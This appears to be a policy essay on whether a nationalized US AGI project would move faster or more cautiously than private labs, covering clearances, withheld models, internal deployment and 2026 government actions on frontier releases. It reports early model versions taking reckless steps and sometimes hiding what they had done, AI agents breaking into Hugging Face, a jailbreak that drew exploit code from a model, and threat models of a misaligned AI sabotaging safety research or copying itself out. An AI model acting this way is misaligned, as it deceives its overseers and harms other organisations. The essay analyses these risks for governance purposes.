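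The power plants, hospitals, water utilities and reactors in these studies all answered to an outside regulator that kept records of their failures. A secret AGI project might have only its own inspectors, or inspectors who report to the same President who wants results from it. The Atomic Energy Commission is a closer precedent because it both ran the bomb tests and set their radiation limits. The National Security Council and the President had to approve each plan, but they considered the tests vital to national security. In later tests with large numbers of troops, military commanders took over their soldiers' radiation safety, although the military wanted realistic combat conditions.

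According to Davies and Probst, the Energy Department's nuclear sites had the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. Weak outside control may be one reason. But making nuclear weapons produces a lot of dangerous waste under any owner, so we can't tell from these sites how much of the damage an independent regulator would have prevented.

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation applies only in part to a state AGI project. A shortage of money should matter less, because Congress would probably pay generously for something it considered vital to national security. The difficulty of punishing a public body would matter more, because no regulator could credibly threaten to close the country's only AGI project without the President's support. Such a project would probably skip precautions more often to save time than to save money, and secrecy would make this hard for outsiders to detect.

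### Leaving development in private hands

In 1977 the political scientists Wilson and Rachal argued that people who want more regulation may do better to leave day-to-day work to private companies, because governments regulate themselves badly. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, reaches a similar position on AI. In this model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. The host government sets the rules and can block a product or stop the development of more advanced models until they meet safety standards, but it promises not to nationalize the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them.

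Bostrom prefers ordinary corporate and property law because it is well established, while a national AGI project would need new, untested arrangements. If a company developed AGI under existing law, it and the government would each have some power to resist the other. He contrasts this with the original Manhattan Project, which only a handful of congressional leaders knew about. Harry Truman, as Vice President, did not learn of it until Roosevelt died. Bostrom also hopes that rival countries would race less urgently if they held shares and votes in the leading company, though he doubts this would persuade them to give up their own projects.

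He admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, so he suggests closer ties, such as government representatives inside the company or a permanent oversight board. But officials who help run a project, or whose government owns shares in it, may find it harder to act as independent regulators. This arrangement could then develop some of the same weaknesses as a state project.

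A company under ordinary law also faces ordinary liability, which does little to prevent catastrophes. Hausman argues that limited liability gives the owners of nuclear plants too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Bostrom's model doesn't rely on lawsuits alone, because the government can still stop the company. But a government that wanted to race could decline to stop it, and one version of the model lets the government help a chosen company get ahead with subsidies, exemptions from regulation and limits on rivals' access to chips.

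## Would bureaucracy slow a state project even if nobody wanted caution?

A government that wanted to race would still have to vet its staff, pay them on federal terms and buy equipment under federal rules. So some people who don't expect a state project to be careful still expect it to be slow. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson think a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic but can't tell whether this would outweigh the gain from pooling the companies' chips.

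The delay would depend on how much of the work moved into government. A company regulated through licences and orders keeps its own employees, offices and suppliers. A state project at a secure site would bring all of these under federal rules, including rules on who may enter the building.

### Security clearances

To get a clearance, a person fills in a long form, investigators check it, and other officials decide whether to trust the applicant. The government measures how long this takes in several ways, and for a Top Secret clearance the longest figure is more than four times the shortest.

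| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, January–March 2026 | 57 days | 44 days | Fastest 90% |
| Whole process, all agencies, October–December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days | Fastest 90% |
| Whole process, defence contractors, 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |

The 57-day figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and is down from 163 days for the same investigation three quarters earlier. *DCSA Processing Times*, Jones's guide for employers, gives the figures for all agencies. Contractors' employees, the closest match to an AI company's staff, wait 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, and more than half of that is spent waiting for the final decision after the investigation has ended. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that agencies missed their targets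 for nearly every phase. According to Jones, GAO also found many of the published times inaccurate, though the agencies say they have since corrected the calculation.

Most people start work sooner, after a preliminary check. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the share at about 80 percent, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Jones says this check takes an average of 23 days for the most sensitive posts. Someone who already has a clearance can move to another job within the Defense Department in a day or two.

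A determined government could also move people to the front of the clearance queue. Investigators had more than 152,000 cases waiting in mid-2026, so a company with 5,000 employees would add only about 3 percent to the backlog. Clearances would be a serious obstacle for a project that hired many newcomers at ordinary priority, but a fairly small one for a project the President cared about.

### Pay and foreign staff

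The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington stops at $195,200, according to IFP, a think tank. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. That would be about $390,000 and almost $1 million, respectively. Agencies can pay some scientists above the scale, but nowhere near that much. Federal ethics rules can also force an official to sell shares in a former employer or stay out of decisions that affect the company.

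Some researchers would accept the lower pay. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many are leaving industry for drastically lower salaries at universities because they want more freedom in their research. A secret project would struggle to attract these people, since it could hardly let them publish.

The government can avoid its own pay scale by paying a private organization to run a research centre, as NASA does with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Setting one up takes time. The Commerce Department announced a plan for a cybersecurity centre and signed the contract to run it seventeen months later, in September 2014. Such centres can also become more bureaucratic with age. After complaints about how the Energy Department managed its centres, the department increased its oversight, and people then complained about micromanagement.

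A state project couldn't use money to get around citizenship rules. Frontier companies employ many researchers from other countries, and non-citizens normally can't get an American security clearance. The export controls of June 2026 had a similar effect at Anthropic, where they briefly barred foreign staff from two of the company's own models. A state project that excluded foreign researchers would lose their work, and some might take their knowledge to a rival country.

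### The government's own AI testers

The US government already has a small office of frontier AI specialists. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department, tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its technical staff is widely considered among the best in Washington.

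The center gets $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that it would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked it to do. Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The center's British counterpart has more than three times the staff and, by Transformer's count, almost six times the money.

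On 30 September 2026, more than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring, and restricted employment to US citizens. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that the center needs more resources and that the experts it wants could easily earn more elsewhere. A House bill would give the center $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, but Transformer reports that a House rule on spending ceilings kept the amount lower.

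The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, and the head of its parent institute has been standing in since. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, staff were informally reporting to a White House office and the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

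The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power stations and hospitals against hackers, has had similar trouble. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, write that it lost about 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, and that the rest then went on furlough during a 75-day shutdown. The plan in May was to fill about 300 posts. IFP adds that the agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

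This record is a poor guide to how fast a state AGI project would go. Some of it reflects bureaucracy, but much of it reflects choice, since a government that wanted to spend $84 million on testing could find the money. It does suggest which work gets delayed when nobody powerful is pushing for speed. These problems didn't stop any company from training a model, but they left the government with fewer people to examine the models and defend against them.

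### HealthCare.gov

Purchasing rules can also cause delays. Federal agencies must normally invite competing bids for a large contract. A losing bidder can challenge the result, and a timely challenge usually puts work on hold for up to 100 days while the agency waits for a decision. Officials can lift this hold if they declare the need urgent.

But the best-known failure of a federal computer project came more from poor management than from waiting. HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 so people could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's most important domestic law. The site broke down within hours, and only six people enrolled on the first day.

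The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, had divided the work among dozens of contractors and tried to integrate it itself. The project had taken years, but the agency changed its requirements late and kept the opening date, which left about two weeks to test the whole system. Four days before the opening, the head of the agency signed a memo acknowledging that incomplete security testing posed a high risk.

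A team that included engineers from private companies then repaired the site, and by early December it worked for most users. The repair required skilled people and someone with authority over all the contractors. The project had lacked both, even though it had presidential support and plenty of money from the beginning.

### Operation Warp Speed

A government in a hurry can remove a lot of delay. On 15 May 2020, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the health and defense departments to produce Covid-19 vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first one on 11 December, less than seven months later, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years.

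| Usual practice | What changed in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Agencies buy under detailed federal procurement rules | Officials made many of the deals through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of those rules |
| Suppliers fill orders in their normal sequence | The Defense Production Act put vaccine makers' supplies first |
| A company builds up production after its trials succeed | The government paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked |
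| Injured people can sue the manufacturer | A 2005 emergency law gave manufacturers broad immunity |
| A vaccine needs a full licence | The FDA gave a faster emergency authorization |

The government kept the large trials, in which tens of thousands of volunteers received either a vaccine or a placebo. In October 2020 the FDA told companies it wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose. This made authorization before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely, and Trump publicly objected. The program therefore cut delays that served little purpose in an emergency and kept those that could reveal whether a vaccine harmed people.

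The vaccine case is weaker evidence about a state AGI project than the dates suggest. Private companies did most of the work with their own staff and laboratories, so almost nobody had to become a federal employee. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, accepted a large advance order but no U.S. government money for development. Scientists had also been working on the underlying technology for years beforehand.

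AI would be harder to speed up safely in this way. Making doses early risked only money, because nobody outside the trials received one until the results were in. If an AI project starts using a model for research before testing is finished, the danger begins immediately.

### Delay and caution

Bureaucratic delay may take as much time as caution without finding or reducing any danger. A queue for clearances, for example, doesn't get longer when a model starts to deceive its testers, or shorter when the project needs more testers.

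Suppose a state project begins a 180-day training run with engineers who already have Top Secret clearances, and on the same day requests 40 outside safety researchers who have no clearance. If the researchers wait 243 days, the current average for contractors, they will arrive 63 days after the model is finished. Bureaucracy would not have delayed the model, but it would have kept out people who might have found problems with it. Temporary access could shorten the wait, but only for researchers who are US citizens.

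In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, outside researchers like these help expose Agent-4. Its copies work so fast in that story that they would make about 35 years of ordinary algorithmic progress while a contractor waited for a clearance. Copies of a model don't need a salary, a visa or a background check, so as they do more of the research, the remaining red tape falls increasingly on the people supervising them.

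Officials under pressure also want to waive whatever delays the result, and they can easily cut a safety test along with the purchasing rules because the two can look much alike. The FDA could defend the two months of data it required in 2020 because doctors and companies understood what the data were for. A board that asked a state AI project for two months of testing would find the request harder to defend, since researchers don't agree on which tests would show that an advanced model is safe.

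### How much delay would remain

A government can avoid much of the bureaucracy that people expect to slow a state project. It can speed up clearances, use special purchasing agreements and leave researchers on a contractor's payroll. The nuclear weapons program relied mostly on contractors' employees, and an AGI project could rely on the employees of existing AI companies in the same way. This would preserve most of the companies' speed, although foreign staff would still be a problem.

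A declaration of urgency can't create experienced managers or make researchers want to work in secret, although others expect it to remove all these obstacles. A merged project might own more chips than any company and still use them badly if every large experiment needed approval from officials who didn't understand it. HealthCare.gov had a fixed deadline and the President's attention, but its launch still failed.

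A state project would probably lose the most time in its first year, when it had to move people, settle contracts and decide who was in charge. It would lose less later, as it learned how to work within the rules and AI did more of the work. By the time AI reached human level, which is when Hadshar and Davidson think a slowdown would be most valuable, bureaucracy would probably slow the research very little.

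## Would a state project release its AI or keep it for government use?

A company that builds a powerful model eventually has to sell access to it to fund the next one. A state project gets its money from the government budget, so its officials could build an AGI and never let the public use it. Bureaucracy might delay such a project by a few months, but a decision to withhold the AGI could delay its use outside government by years.

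### Why a state would keep it

Releasing a model to customers makes it easier to copy, because a competitor who asks it enough questions can train a cheaper model on the answers. Some customers may also be criminals. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

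Armed forces also gain more from a system their rivals don't have. A state may want to hide both its AI and what the AI discovers. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw to the software's maintainers, who fixed it. An intelligence agency might have kept the flaw secret and used it to spy.

If officials think an AI is too dangerous to sell, it is probably good at something the government wants done, such as breaking into foreign networks or designing weapons. They can also give it the computing power that customers would have used. Delaying public release can therefore bring forward military and research use.

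### A secret that others rediscovered

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second, private key that decrypts those messages. Most secure internet connections now depend on this technique.

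James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997, according to the NSA's tribute *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. But the technique became public much sooner, because researchers at Stanford published the general idea in 1976 and a team at MIT found a practical version the following year. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Whitfield Diffie, one of the Stanford researchers, later accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

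GCHQ seems to have gained little from its head start in public-key encryption. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier notes that the first military device to use it did not appear until the 1980s. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ was reportedly unsure whether the method was foolproof. Mathematicians anywhere could try to break the Stanford and MIT work once it was public, while GCHQ could ask only people with clearances to test its own.

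So secrecy does not guarantee that the state will use a discovery quickly or that the public will get it late. An AGI project might keep its lead for longer, because a frontier training run needs a large data centre, while the researchers at Stanford needed little more than paper and time. A government can find large data centres and control the supply of chips at home, but it can't stop a rival state from reaching the same result and releasing it first.

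### A weaker version for the public

Civilians got GPS, the American satellite navigation system, early but in a worse form. The Defense Department launched the first satellite in 1978. President Reagan offered civilians free use in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. From 1990 the military added errors to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons precisely.

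The government was soon working against its own policy. During the Gulf War, the military turned the errors off because it was short of military receivers and had to give many troops civilian ones. The Coast Guard then began broadcasting corrections that removed most of the errors for ships near the coast.

President Clinton said in 1996 that he intended to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within a decade. Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the practice would end at midnight on 1 May. Civilian accuracy improved from about 100 metres to 10 metres or better, according to the aviation journalist Ramon Lopez. The Pentagon gave up little, since it kept permission to degrade the signal again in a particular region. In 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites without the feature, according to *Selective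 Availability*, a page on its GPS website.

A state AGI project might make the same compromise, keeping the full model for the government and releasing a restricted one to everyone else. This would be easier to defend to voters and businesses than keeping everything secret. But the gap could last long after the public version became useful, as it did with GPS, where civilians waited ten years for the errors to end.

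### What companies already hold back

AI companies have started to make this compromise themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Six weeks later Anthropic announced the model but decided against a general release, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that look after important software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more on 2 June. These reportedly included NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

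The public got Fable 5, a version with safeguards, a week later. The US government already had access to the restricted model, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) noted. Anthropic has kept this division in later versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organizations can currently use Mythos, though Anthropic said it aimed to make Mythos 5 more broadly available.

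OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking. In September 2026 it planned to release the model but limit its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI meant to widen access after watching how the model performed. While Astra was delayed, vetted defenders could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an older model.

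Anthropic's staff therefore had Mythos 15 weeks before the public had a restricted version. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. A company that earns most of its revenue from recent models can't delay release much longer than this, but a state project could delay it for several years.

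The difference between state and private projects might shrink as AI improves. Stix and colleagues argue that a company whose AI could do the work of its researchers might gain more by using the system than by selling it, and would not want competitors to have it. They point to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only planned product is a superintelligence. If other companies took the same approach, a private AGI could go unreleased for as long as a state one, and nationalization would do little to delay its release.

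### Soldiers currently come after the public

The US military mostly gets its frontier models from companies, and it often gets them late. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which first offered its staff Google's Gemini. The platform had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By the end of August it had 1.7 million, out of about 3 million military and civilian staff. These figures count everyone who has used the platform, so they don't show how many people rely on it.

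OpenAI announced in February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would join the platform. It went live there on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes as months of security testing. By then the public had been using ChatGPT for almost four years. Konrad Defense writes that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires suppliers to provide their latest models within 30 days of public release. Even if every supplier met that deadline, the public would still get the models first.

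Most of the work on GenAI.mil is administrative, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Describing a more ambitious project, the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps had used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) repeats the claim and adds that the Pentagon is developing separate AI for combat on classified networks.

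A state project would probably put government use before public release. Its engineers could build a model for classified networks from the start and have officers try it before training ended, instead of adapting a finished commercial product. The Pentagon is also in a hurry. Alex Friedland, of a Georgetown University research centre, reports that Hegseth wants to buy "the 85% solution" and improve it later. That may be sensible for a truck, whose faults engineers can find and fix one by one, but it is riskier for an AI that might hide its faults.

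Research use could grow just as quickly. A government could give its own model to national laboratories without offering it to customers. In 2025 the Energy Department announced nine new supercomputers at three of these laboratories, the largest with 100,000 AI chips. One will run classified simulations of nuclear weapons, and another will support open AI research.

### What secrecy costs and what it buys

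The more people use a model, the sooner they find its rare faults. If a fault appears once in every 100 million conversations, a project whose 10,000 staff each have ten conversations a day would see it about once every three years. Users of a public product with 100 million conversations a day would see it about once a day. But finding faults this way is useful only if people can survive them, so public release is a bad way to learn that a model can help make a deadly virus.

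Outsiders also learn what AI can do by using it, but a developer can tell them a lot without releasing the system. Anthropic published more than 240 pages on Mythos Preview while refusing to sell the model generally. A state project could do the same, although officials would hesitate to let China know exactly what the system could and couldn't do.

The gradual adaptation that regular releases allow is harder to replace. If AI improves noticeably every six months and a state holds its systems back for three years, a sudden release would force schools, employers and hospitals to adjust to six improvements at once, with no experience of the earlier systems. If the state never released them, a rival's release or a theft might still cause the same shock.

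Withholding a model limits misuse and copying, and it can give defenders time. The organizations with early access to Mythos Preview could look for flaws in their own software before the public had a model that might find them. This benefit depends on the state using the delay to fix flaws, as Anthropic's partners did, and sharing the results. Restricting access for a few months before a wider release would keep much of that benefit, with much smaller drawbacks than years of secrecy.

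### The dangers of internal use

A model can do a lot of harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to apply weaker safeguards to internal systems than to products. For example, developers often experiment with versions that never refuse a request. They also have an obvious reason to drop safeguards that make a model less capable when only colleagues will use it. An internal system may also have access to the company's code and computing power, and perhaps to the process that trains its successor.

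The report concentrates on two dangers. A misaligned AI that hides its aims could do much of the company's AI research and pass those aims on to later models, or a small group could use a very capable AI to gain power that nobody else can see or check. Stix and colleagues do not analyse nationalization, but they say in a footnote that many of the same concerns would remain if governments took control of the companies. The danger from a small group could be worse in a state project, because its leaders would already command soldiers and police.

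Much of this is speculation, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, because companies publish so little about their internal systems. The law does little to change that. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examines more than 20 US and EU legal texts and finds that most could be read as covering internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that existing rules do not specify what companies should reveal about it.

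Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking its alignment, which it had never done for an earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, under monitoring. Early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, and in very rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Internal use therefore tested the model better than the review did, but it also gave the model its first chance to do real damage.

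A government that withholds a misaligned AI prevents some of the harm it could do, but by no means all of it.

| What a misaligned AI might do | Does it need public release? |
|---|---|
| Manipulate millions of ordinary users | Yes |
| Fail in the same way at thousands of businesses | Yes |
| Sabotage safety research or pass its aims to its successor | No |
| Copy itself to computers outside the project | No |
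| Break into other organizations | No |
| Give commanders false information or misuse a weapon | No |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. A state project might prevent such an attack by running its AI on a network with no internet connection, and it could probably enforce this more strictly than a company could. Sabotage of AI research would be much harder to prevent, because an AI can't do the research without access to the project's code and experiments. The more of this research officials handed to the AI to speed up the project, the more opportunities a misaligned AI would have to sabotage it.

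## How has the US government weighed speed against caution in AI?

The United States has no state AGI project to examine, but in 2026 its government repeatedly had to decide whether companies could release frontier models and on what terms. Early in the year it penalized Anthropic for placing too many limits on its AI, and in June it made the company withdraw a model because officials thought the limits were too weak.

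### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. Government experts had tested Fable 5 beforehand. They also approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

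Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model inside or outside the United States. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

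Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases by frontier companies. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

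Anthropic then tried the task on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. But if the results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same code without Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

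Officials could have made a better case than the Amazon report gave them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from doing the same, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that removes a model's safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. A cautious government might not want to wait for that, but officials knew all this before 9 June, when they let the release go ahead.

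The legal basis was also weak. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an expert told Reuters that this was the first use of the act's power over emerging technologies. Export control specialists doubted that the rules covered access over the internet, which is how customers normally use an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use a rule about foreign military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

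In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same abilities, what evidence the department had, and who would decide when access could return. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

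On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He kept the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also offered officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter lets the department bring the licence back if circumstances change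 or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to a hearing or an appeal.

The public therefore lost access to Fable 5 for about as long as a company might take to fix a serious fault, and a fault was fixed. But the fix probably did not make anyone much safer if weaker models could do the same thing.

### The Pentagon wanted fewer limits

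The Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over what the department's staff could do with Claude. When Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in early June.

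Both departments cited national security, but one objected that Anthropic restricted its model too much and the other that it restricted it too little. These positions are compatible if officials mainly want control, because a government can want a model that foreign spies can't reach and that its own armed forces can use as they like.

In the short run, the label slowed military use, because it deprived contractors of one of the best models. It was presumably meant to discourage other companies from imposing similar limits, which would speed up military use later. A state project would not need such a label, because no company could refuse. Any limits on weapons or surveillance would have to come from Congress, the courts or the officials themselves.

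### A voluntary order with a threat behind it

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that rejected compulsory licensing of AI models. The order's scope had narrowed over successive drafts. According to Tom's Hardware, officials briefed the companies on the order in the spring, and an early, unsigned draft would have made compliance mandatory. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

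By May the plan was a voluntary government review of new AI models, lasting up to 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it when some were already on their way. Trump said America was leading China and everyone else, and he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. On 2 June he signed a version that limited the review to 30 days. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reports that many AI companies had wanted a shorter review.

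The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the following process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count, using classified tests of their hacking ability.
2. A company that volunteers gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets the model.
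3. The company and the government together choose the partners that receive it early.

The tests measure only how well a model can hack. A model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The 30 days begin after a company has built the model, and its staff can keep using it in the meantime. Other parts of the order help federal agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities get AI tools to defend their networks, so the order speeds up some government use while delaying release.

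The process soon proved less voluntary than it looked. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and OpenAI made clear it would have preferred a normal release. By 8 July the administration had lifted the limits. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that this was not an approval, because OpenAI had never needed one.

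OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products on a Friday afternoon, so it had good reason to agree. When Kessler was asked in July what would make the next company cooperate, he said that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" against those that ignored the voluntary process. In that sense the government already had some control over release, but no settled rules for using it.

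### Accords and task forces

In September, after Amodei called for slower progress, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. Two weeks later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

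On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its 120-day deadline falls in early 2027. Clayton's appointment suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a matter of secrets and foreign rivals, though Bessent's membership suggests that it is considering the economy too.

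The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. Its job is to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, and to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It can act against people who steal or abuse models, but its stated aims don't cover companies that train them carelessly.

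Other decisions late in the year prepared for stronger AI by reducing the harm it could do, without delaying any model. By late November the government had a national policy on screening orders for synthetic genetic material, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. In early December three federal cyber agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and hacking. The government and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, thezvi's *AI #197* reports.

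Officials have also talked about buying shares in AI companies. The small non-voting stakes that Kalash describes would give the government a financial interest in growth but no power to stop anything. If the Treasury owned 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, a long pause that cut the company's value by a fifth would reduce the value of the public's stake by $10 billion, and the same officials might have to decide whether to order that pause.

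### The risks officials named

| Decision | Risk named | Development | Internal and military use | Public release | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's label on Anthropic | A supplier's limits on military use | No direct effect | Slower for Claude, perhaps faster later | No direct effect | Yes, on defence contractors |
| Executive order, 2 June | Misuse, falling behind | No effect | Faster for government defenders | Slower by up to 30 days or more | No |
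| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign access, misuse | Little effect | Briefly slower | Stopped for 18 days | Yes, with criminal penalties |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | Security, without details | No effect | No known effect | Restricted for about 12 days | No |
| White House Accord | Weak controls at companies | None so far | None so far | None so far | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Not yet clear | None so far | None so far | None so far | No |
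| Justice Department task force | Foreign and criminal misuse, falling behind | No effect | No effect | No effect | Only on prosecutors |

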